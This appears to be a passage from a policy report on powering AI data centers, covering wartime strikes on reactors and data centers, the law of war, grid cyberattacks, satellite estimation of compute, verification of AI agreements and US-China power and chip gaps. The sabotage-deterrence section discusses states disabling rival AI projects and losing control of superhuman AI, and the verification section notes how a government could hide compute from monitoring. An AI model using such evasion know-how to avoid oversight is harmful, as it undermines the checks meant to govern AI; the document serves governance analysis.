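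The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine is the best evidence of what happens to a reactor in a war. Russian forces seized it in March 2022, and its six reactors, which total about 5,700 MW, have supplied no electricity to the grid since that September. Drones struck one of the reactor buildings in April 2024 without causing a release of radioactive material. By October 2025 the plant had lost all outside power ten times, the last time for about a month, and had to run its cooling pumps on diesel generators.

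The concrete protected the reactors, and no strike disabled one, but a campus next door would still have lost its entire nuclear supply within six months.

Ukraine's other nuclear plants have kept running, but attacks on the grid still reduce their output. After a large Russian missile attack in November 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that only two of the country's nine operating reactors were at full power. Co-location would not avoid this problem, because a reactor would still need its grid connection.

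Even a small chance of a radioactive release makes a strike near a reactor different from one near a gas plant, because a precautionary evacuation could empty an undamaged campus. The danger of a release may also discourage attackers, as it apparently has in Ukraine, where Russia has hit gas and coal plants much harder than working reactors. It would be much less of a deterrent to saboteurs who want to cause panic.

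### Gas plants and what lies outside the fence

A gas campus can keep running with some of its generators damaged, especially if it has many small ones spaced apart. Its gas supply is harder to protect because the pipeline, compressor stations and processing plants belong to other companies, and most are far from the campus. Repair crews can often fix a break in a buried pipe within days, but replacing a destroyed compressor station or processing plant takes much longer.

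Repair times after an attack vary widely. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil processing plant and a nearby oil field, stopping about half the country's oil production. Saudi air defenses did not stop the attack. The state oil company restored most of the output within weeks, helped by spare equipment and a large workforce.

In March 2026, Iranian missiles damaged Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest site for exporting liquefied gas. QatarEnergy's chief executive said the damage had removed 17% of the country's export capacity and would take three to five years to repair. The repair time probably depends on which equipment the missiles hit, because large custom-built machines are harder to replace than ordinary valves and pipes.

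For a campus owner, stored fuel is the most useful protection against an attack on the pipeline. The four-day supply discussed earlier, which was sized for a winter storm, could cover the repair of a damaged pipe but not the loss of a processing plant. Large fuel tanks also need protection.

### What the law of war protects

Under international law, an object is either civilian, in which case nobody may attack it, or a military objective. There is no separate category for "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

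A data center that runs an army's targeting software would probably meet both conditions. An attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians, and may not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

All three attackers in 2026 gave reasons, some better than others. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. A company's support for an army does not make every building it owns a military objective, so Iran would have to show how these particular data centers were used. Russia argued that Ukrainian military intelligence had used one of the sites it hit, according to Morales, which is the right kind of argument if true. Kyiv described its strikes as a response to Russia's. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine would also need to show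 that the Yandex sites had a military use.

An attack on a training campus could be easier to justify legally than an attack on a cloud data center. Destroying a cloud data center can cut off payments and medical services for millions of people, and the attacker has to weigh that harm. Far fewer civilians depend from hour to hour on a campus that trains models for one company, some of them for military use. Its islanded gas plant supplies no homes or hospitals, so attacking it would also be easier to justify than attacking a public substation.

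A company's statements about its military work can also affect its data centers' exposure to attack. xAI said in court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. That may help xAI in the lawsuit over its turbines, but an enemy could cite the statement to argue that the data centers running Grok are military objectives.

Article 56 forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if an attack could release radioactive material and cause severe civilian losses. Under the same condition, it forbids attacks on other military objectives at or near a station. Attacking a campus beside a reactor could therefore be illegal even if attacking the same campus elsewhere would be legal.

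A nuclear power station loses its special protection if it gives "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. A reactor wired directly to a campus that runs military AI fits the first condition better than one supplying the whole grid. The second condition would be hard to meet, since an attacker could usually cut a power line instead. Article 56 also requires states to try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear stations, so a government that puts a military AI campus beside a reactor is going against the spirit of the rule that would protect the reactor.

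The bigger limitation is that some states have not joined the Protocol. More than 170 states are parties, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the UAE. The United States and Iran signed it but have not ratified it, and Israel has not signed. France and Britain joined but stated that they could not promise nuclear stations absolute protection.

A state that has joined the Protocol owes its treaty duties only to states that have also joined, or that accept and apply the rules during the conflict. The United States has not joined, so China would not automatically owe an American reactor the protection of Article 56, and an American developer should not count on it. Customary law, which binds every state, still requires attackers to distinguish civilian from military objects, avoid excessive civilian harm, and take particular care around nuclear plants. According to the American military's own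 manual, these ordinary rules are enough.

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the ability to sabotage AI projects could keep the peace. The paper starts from the possibility that one state builds AI far more capable than any human. That state could then dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

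States have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project, according to Hendrycks and his coauthors. They could begin with spying and with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, they could attack the power plants and cooling systems that data centers need, and eventually the data centers themselves. Every state knows that its own project is exposed in this way, so none makes an all-out bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build large data centers away from cities, and allow some inspection of each other's projects.

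Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney dispute the analogy to nuclear deterrence in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and largely out of sight, so a rival may not know when to act. It could wait for certainty and act too late, or act on suspicion and start a war over an ordinary training run. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months.

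Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization, raise another objection, about escalation, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). MAIM depends on states being willing to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction discourages first strikes through the threat of retaliation. If the target has nuclear weapons, threatening to bomb its data centers may not be believable, and carrying out the threat could be catastrophic.

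Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence has often worked without an exact red line, and that the alternatives are worse. They have a point about red lines, since states routinely leave their thresholds vague. But a vague threshold is more dangerous when a state must act before an event than when it only has to retaliate afterwards.

The attacks of 2026 are weak evidence on either side, because the countries were already at war and none was trying to stop a leading AI project. But they show that governments will bomb data centers, which makes the threat more believable in wartime. They also suggest that such strikes invite retaliation, since Ukraine attacked Yandex within weeks of Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. If Yandex's account of its supercomputers is accurate, even a successful strike may cause only a short delay. Phillips O'Brien, a scholar of war, expects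 data centers to become targets in conflicts short of war as well (O'Brien 2026, *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*).

On October 18, someone reportedly tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, and Russia allegedly commissioned the attack. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

A desert campus with its own off-grid power plant fits the recommendation to build away from cities, because a rival could stop it without blacking out a town. For the same reason, a rival might be more willing to attack it. Putting a reactor beside the campus makes an attack much more dangerous for everyone, which could either deter it or turn a limited act of sabotage into a disaster. Training across multiple sites weakens the threat in every case, since no single strike would permanently stop the run.

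### Intrusion into power controls

In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. This was the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. The distributors restored power within hours by sending crews to operate the switches by hand, which is a good argument for keeping manual controls.

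In February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the computer systems of American energy, water, transport and communications organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, rather than mainly spying. China denies involvement.

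An attack in Poland on December 29, 2025, is more relevant to on-site power because it targeted many small plants at once. According to CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment at the farms and cut their communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating and the heat supply continued. CISA then warned American operators about similar weaknesses.

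A gas campus with hundreds of identical engines could have a similar problem. Having many engines protects the campus against mechanical breakdowns, but they may share control software and a supplier that maintains them remotely. Someone who gained control of the supplier's remote connection could affect all of them. The systems that smooth or reduce the computers' power draw need the same protection as the generators' controls, because a sudden change in load can trip a small plant.

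Cybersecurity rules are again stricter for nuclear plants. The NRC requires their owners to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response. The older reactors also still rely heavily on analog controls. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover plants and control centers that matter to the interconnected grid, with lighter requirements for smaller ones, so they probably don't apply to an islanded gas plant. The Transportation Security Administration has required owners of critical pipelines to take precautions since 2021, when a ransomware attack that reached only the Colonial Pipeline Company's business network led the company to shut its main fuel line for several days.

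A state that approves an islanded plant could require it to meet the missing standards as a condition of the permit. It could also ask the operators to show that they can disconnect the plant from outside networks and run it by hand, since a procedure they have never tried may not work in an emergency.

### Air defense, dispersal, spare equipment and insurance

Air defense works better for a few valuable sites than for a whole industry. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion, roughly five weeks of rental income for a 1,000 MW campus, so scarcity is a bigger obstacle than money. A battery that guards a private campus cannot guard a city or an air base. Guns and small interceptor drones are cheaper and better suited to stopping slow drones, but they offer little protection against ballistic missiles.

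In the United States, a company generally may not shoot down or jam a drone, even over its own property. Congress has given that power to certain federal agencies and, in December 2025, to trained state and local police. A campus owner can install sensors to detect drones but needs an agreement with an agency that can stop them.

Concrete shelters add useful protection. Ukraine has built them around many large transformers, where they protect against fragments and some drones. Data centers in Cold War bunkers are much better protected, and the UAE has considered building new data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware. But burying the computers does little to protect a campus's power supply. Gas turbines need air, and both the generators and the computers have to release large amounts of heat at the surface.

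Dispersal is more reliable but expensive if a company wants to keep its full capacity. Suppose six equal sites together carry 1,000 MW of computing. They need 1,200 MW of total capacity to survive the loss of any one site, as Yandex practiced, and 2,000 MW to survive the loss of any three. The additional 800 MW would sit idle most of the time and could otherwise earn $8 billion to $10 billion a year.

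Few companies would pay that for training, which can run more slowly after an attack. The expense is easier to justify for a live service that an army or a hospital relies on. The sites also need to be far enough apart that one campaign cannot easily reach them all, which three Yandex data centers were not, even though they were in different regions.

Copying checkpoints to a distant site costs very little by comparison, and the experience of Yandex's and AWS's customers suggests it should be the first precaution. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, so the second site needs equally good security.

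Spare transformers and switchgear shorten repairs only if they survive the attack. A spare stored next to the unit it would replace may be lost with it, so the owner should store it elsewhere and check that a truck or train can deliver it. Some American utilities share spare transformers for emergencies, but an islanded campus may have no right to use them and should make its own arrangement in advance.

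Insurance spreads the financial loss from an attack but does not restore the destroyed computers. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so an owner has to buy separate cover. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the cost of insuring data centers in the Gulf has risen. The federal scheme that compensates the public after a nuclear plant accident excludes claims from an act of war. A developer who says a site is insured should be able to show that the policy covers an attack by a foreign state, including one the state denies.

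Customers may bear the loss themselves. On the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to classify drone and missile attacks as force majeure and disclaimed liability for the consequences. A government that depends on a private campus should read the force majeure clause in its own contract, and decide in advance which work would move elsewhere and who would have to give up chips to make room for it.

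## Judging what changes between governments and companies, and between states

A company with its own power plant can run its computers without a grid operator's cooperation, but it needs more permits, and outsiders can see and count its generators. The public could end up with more or less control over AI, depending on which powers a government intends to use. Private power plants also affect competition between states, because they let American companies switch on chips sooner than the grid would allow. So far, though, the supply of chips explains more of the gap between the United States and China than these plants do.

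### What an islanded campus escapes

Private generation weakens the fastest controls. A grid operator can order a connected customer to cut its load within minutes. On a campus disconnected from the grid, nobody outside the company can give that order, so officials have to rely on permits and courts. In Vineland, New Jersey, inspectors took about nine months to find generators running without a permit.

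| Public power | Campus on the grid | Islanded gas campus | Campus wired to a reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the supply quickly | Grid operator, in a shortage | None in routine use | Grid operator, for any grid service; NRC, for reactor safety |
| See how much electricity it uses | Utility's meter | Owner's meters, or the pipeline company's gas records | Plant's and grid operator's meters |
| Refuse or limit the plant | Siting of new lines and substations | Air permit and pipeline route | Reactor license |

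None of these powers was designed to control AI. A grid operator curtails a customer because the grid is short of power, and it has no authority to ask what the customer is training. An air regulator considers pollution, and the NRC considers reactor safety. An official who refused a permit because of a company's AI models would probably lose in court. With an islanded campus, the public therefore loses a power cutoff that a future law could have used, along with the utility's records.

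Developers know that a project's design affects who regulates it. DGS, a Colorado law firm, advises clients on how to structure on-site generation to manage FERC's jurisdiction while meeting their commercial aims.

Governments have also encouraged the move. Data Center Frontier's *Policy Shock* reports that policymakers may make approval of large new customers depend on whether they bring their own power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes the opposite view in *Prohibit Off-Grid and “Behind-the-Meter” Power Generation*. It urges local governments to ban private supply where they can and to approve data centers only if the local grid can serve them. A ban would keep campuses under a grid operator's oversight, but in a region like PJM it would also add their demand to a grid already short of power plants.

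AI Now would exempt campuses that bring their own renewable power, and that exemption could become important. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models grid connections, islanded gas plants, and two kinds of islanded solar plant with batteries. It counts the value of the computing a company loses while waiting for power as part of each option's energy cost. On that measure, solar panels and batteries supplying direct current to the computers were the cheapest choice in 85% of American locations. The share falls to 55% if gas plants arrive faster than the model's main case assumes. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers have been getting small engines and turbines well before large ones.

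A solar campus needs no pipeline and may need no major air permit, which would leave officials with little control except over land. That control is still considerable because solar takes so much land. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output, a steady 1,000 MW load needs at least 4,000 MW of panels, which would cover roughly 30 square miles.

Building a plant also ties a company to a place. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that a government can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has sunk capital in its territory than one that serves the country from abroad. A $5 billion gas plant strengthens the government's hold on the company much more than leased turbines on trailers do.

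### The government as landlord

A government that leases its own land for an AI campus can attach conditions about the AI itself. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites with long nuclear histories for AI data centers and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. A lease there could require security standards, access for inspectors, or tests of the models.

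Whether the US government sets conditions when it leases federal sites for AI depends on who is president. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease sites on conditions that covered security and clean power. President Trump revoked that order in July.

Reactors on these sites may also not need the usual NRC license, because a May 2025 order told the energy secretary to use the department's own authority to approve private reactors that power AI on its land. The order aimed to have the first one running within 30 months, or by late November 2027. The same department would then promote the campus, lease the land and judge the reactor's safety. Anyone assessing such a project should therefore check which agency authorizes the reactor and read the lease.

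### Estimating compute from cooling, permits and generators

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so cooling equipment is a good guide to a data center's size. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse. It then estimates the power of the computers as

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

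The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans.

Actual cooling capacity could in theory be twice or half what the model predicts. In the cases where Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases, so they are not an independent test.

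The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much power. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, and the method doesn't yet cover them.

Permits help catch such mistakes. Epoch AI had six separate estimates for the OpenAI campus at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building.

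An on-site power plant provides another check on how much computing a site can support, as long as the analyst excludes the plant's spare capacity. If each megawatt of IT power requires 1.4 MW of supply, GW Ranch's normal output would support about 3.6 GW of computers. Counting all its installed turbines would raise that estimate to about 5.5 GW. Gas deliveries would be a better measure of use, if the pipeline company disclosed them.

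Estimating computing capacity from power adds a larger error, because it requires knowing which chips are installed. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on four buildings and estimated that they could support 286 MW of computers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces this to about 216 MW, because companies had reportedly filled only about 76% of the racks in the area. Of that, 170 MW is in the three buildings already running. Satellite photographs showed colored ghost images around the fans, which indicated that the blades were turning.

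Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that there were probably about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Huawei chips inside. They estimate that these have the same total computing capacity as 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The 170 MW Chinese site at Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. When Cottier and Bye wrote, Colossus 2 in the United States had roughly 1,200 per megawatt and about 14 times Horinger's total computing capacity. An analyst who applied Colossus 2's ratio to Horinger would have overestimated Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of 2.5.

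The ratio also changes with time. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that the leading sites get about 40% more computing from each megawatt every year.

Governments cannot simply copy these methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and that Epoch AI has published its method without explaining in detail how to read the images. A regulator that wants its own estimates will need its own image analysts, or legal power to ask the owner.

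### What proposals for verifying AI agreements do with this evidence

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI, and most of these proposals would use power and heat to find data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption, but seven also rely on inspectors at the site.

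The inspectors are necessary because satellites cannot show what the computers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection as feasible within a year, but warns that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Infrared images can at least suggest that a site is in use, because a working data center stays at a nearly constant temperature all day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining images with inspections of suspicious sites, and using cameras inside declared sites to check for hidden rooms and tampering.

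*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a similar sequence, in which unusually high power use leads to a visit, and argues that countries can share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because the data are less sensitive. Sharing electricity data works best for campuses on the grid, where a utility already holds the records. For an off-grid campus, an agreement would need to cover gas deliveries or require sealed meters on the generators.

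A meter that records power many times a second might also help show whether a campus is training a model, since training makes the load swing and serving users mostly does not. The meter would have to be close to the chips, because batteries that smooth the load for the power plant would hide the swings from a meter at the plant.

All these plans are weak on small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A gigawatt campus with its own power plant is a hundred times larger than that threshold and would be very hard to hide. A government that wanted to cheat would do better with many small data centers in ordinary buildings on the public grid, especially if methods for training one model across distant sites keep improving.

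Sales records may be more useful than images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, while its catalog of large data centers at the time covered sites with only 15% of the chips. The catalog's coverage has since grown. Energy evidence can confirm that a declared site is about the right size, but on its own it can't rule out undeclared sites.

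### Power in four countries

The four countries in the table power AI campuses in very different ways. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the waiting times, which cover a typical large project from approval to running chips.

| Country | Electricity | Usual route to power | Typical wait | Scarcest input now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 4.4 trillion kWh generated in 2025 | Grid queue, or on-site gas as a bridge | 24 months | Power that is ready to use |
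| China | 10.6 trillion kWh generated in 2025 | Fast-growing grid, with some direct lines from wind and solar plants | Not estimated | Advanced chips |
| United Arab Emirates | 5,600 MW nuclear plant, with gas and solar | State utilities that officials can direct | 22 months, before the Iran war | American chip licenses, and security |
| France | Net exports of about 89 billion kWh in 2024 | Prepared sites with grid connections | Two to three years | Companies with chips to install |

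China produces about a third of the world's electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China added more than three times France's entire generating capacity in 2025 and plans to add another 1,500 GW by 2030. That is an average of 300 GW a year, compared with the 115 GW of on-site gas plants that Cleanview counted in all stages of planning in the United States. Two-thirds of China's planned growth is renewable, so each gigawatt will produce less energy than a gigawatt of gas plants running day and night, but the Chinese expansion is still much larger.

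China also has a version of dedicated supply. Rules issued in May 2025 let a wind or solar project serve a single customer over its own line. The customer has to use at least 60% of the project's output, and the project has to meet at least 30% of the customer's demand, so the customer can still get most of its power from the grid. American companies usually build private plants because grid connections are delayed, while Chinese companies have less need to do so and are mainly attracted by cheap renewable power.

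The Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to reach 5 GW, that will use nuclear, solar and gas power. OpenAI and its partners have the first gigawatt, and the first 200 MW was due in 2026. The Emirati government can tell its utilities to give the campus priority, which no American governor can do. But the United States controls chip exports, and in November 2025 it authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which would use at most about 150 MW.

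Iran's strikes on data centers in the Gulf have made the region a less attractive place to build them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project in the UAE would normally be worth about 3.5% more than the same project in the United States. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, it would be worth about 8% less.

France has spare nuclear power today. Its net electricity exports in 2024 were equivalent to about 10 GW of steady output, though much less is available on a cold winter evening. In February 2025 the state utility EDF offered data center developers four sites with about 2 GW of grid connections. Campuses there would be in front of the meter, so France is using its reactors to attract data centers without building anything like Susquehanna. Even so, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt projects to match,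 at best, what the leading companies built years earlier.

### Does power decide who leads?

Yew and Wen quote OpenAI's warning that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if the "electron gap" with China persists. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing capacity and cites developers' total focus on getting power quickly.

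Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over its life, more than the $441 million that a doubling of electricity prices would cost. On-site power can save a year or more. They argue that without it, American projects would take about as long as German ones, which take 42 months.

The United States leads China in AI, though China would be ahead if electricity decided who leads. *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency, puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's and the lead of American models at six to nine months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the United States about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025 and China 14%, which implies a ratio of just over five.

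China has enough electricity to match Colossus 2 with Horinger's equipment, but too few chips. Matching it would take about 2,400 MW of IT power, which even with cooling and other services is less than 0.3% of the electricity China generates. It would also take about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that may eventually draw a gigawatt. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make (TechNode, 2026). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as NVIDIA.

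Abundant power helps China use less efficient chips, which need more electricity for the same work, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

The claim is more convincing within the United States, where companies can buy chips but often can't connect them to power. Even there, most AI still runs on the grid. The 4 to 5 GW running on site in the United States is a modest part of the tens of gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates AI computing draws worldwide.

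Requests for grid connections also exaggerate the shortage. Sofi reports that developers requested more than 30,000 MW from the Ohio utility AEP, but the total fell to about 13,000 MW once they had to pay for studies, and they signed contracts for only 5,642 MW.

Sofi thinks politics is becoming a separate constraint. A company that has chips, money and turbines can still be stopped if it lacks a permit. In August, for example, Pennsylvania's governor removed data centers from the state's fast-track permitting program and required developers to commit to paying for the infrastructure they need.

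An outsider can test these explanations by looking for what a finished or nearly finished campus lacks.

| If this binds first | What to look for | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Chips delivered but waiting for electricity | Buildings at Project Jupiter had no power in November |
| Chips | Powered and cooled halls with empty racks | About a quarter of racks empty around Horinger |
| Capital | Projects with a site, permits and customers but no loan | Little among the largest companies |
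| Permits and politics | Equipment ordered and money committed, with an approval missing | Project Jupiter's air permit; Nebius's gas engines in New Jersey |

New data centers take time to fill, so empty racks at Horinger don't prove a shortage of chips. Project Jupiter appears in two rows because it lacked both a permit and gas.

In most cases, the latest of four dates shows what held up a campus: when the chips were available, when the financing closed, when the last permit arrived, and when firm power was ready. Companies rarely publish all four, but a government could require them as a condition of a tax break or a federal lease.

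The answer may also change. Huawei's output is currently limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei's chips would still be much weaker. But if Chinese computing capacity grows quickly as the memory arrives, while finished American campuses are still waiting for power, the gap in electricity supply between the two countries will matter far more than it does now.
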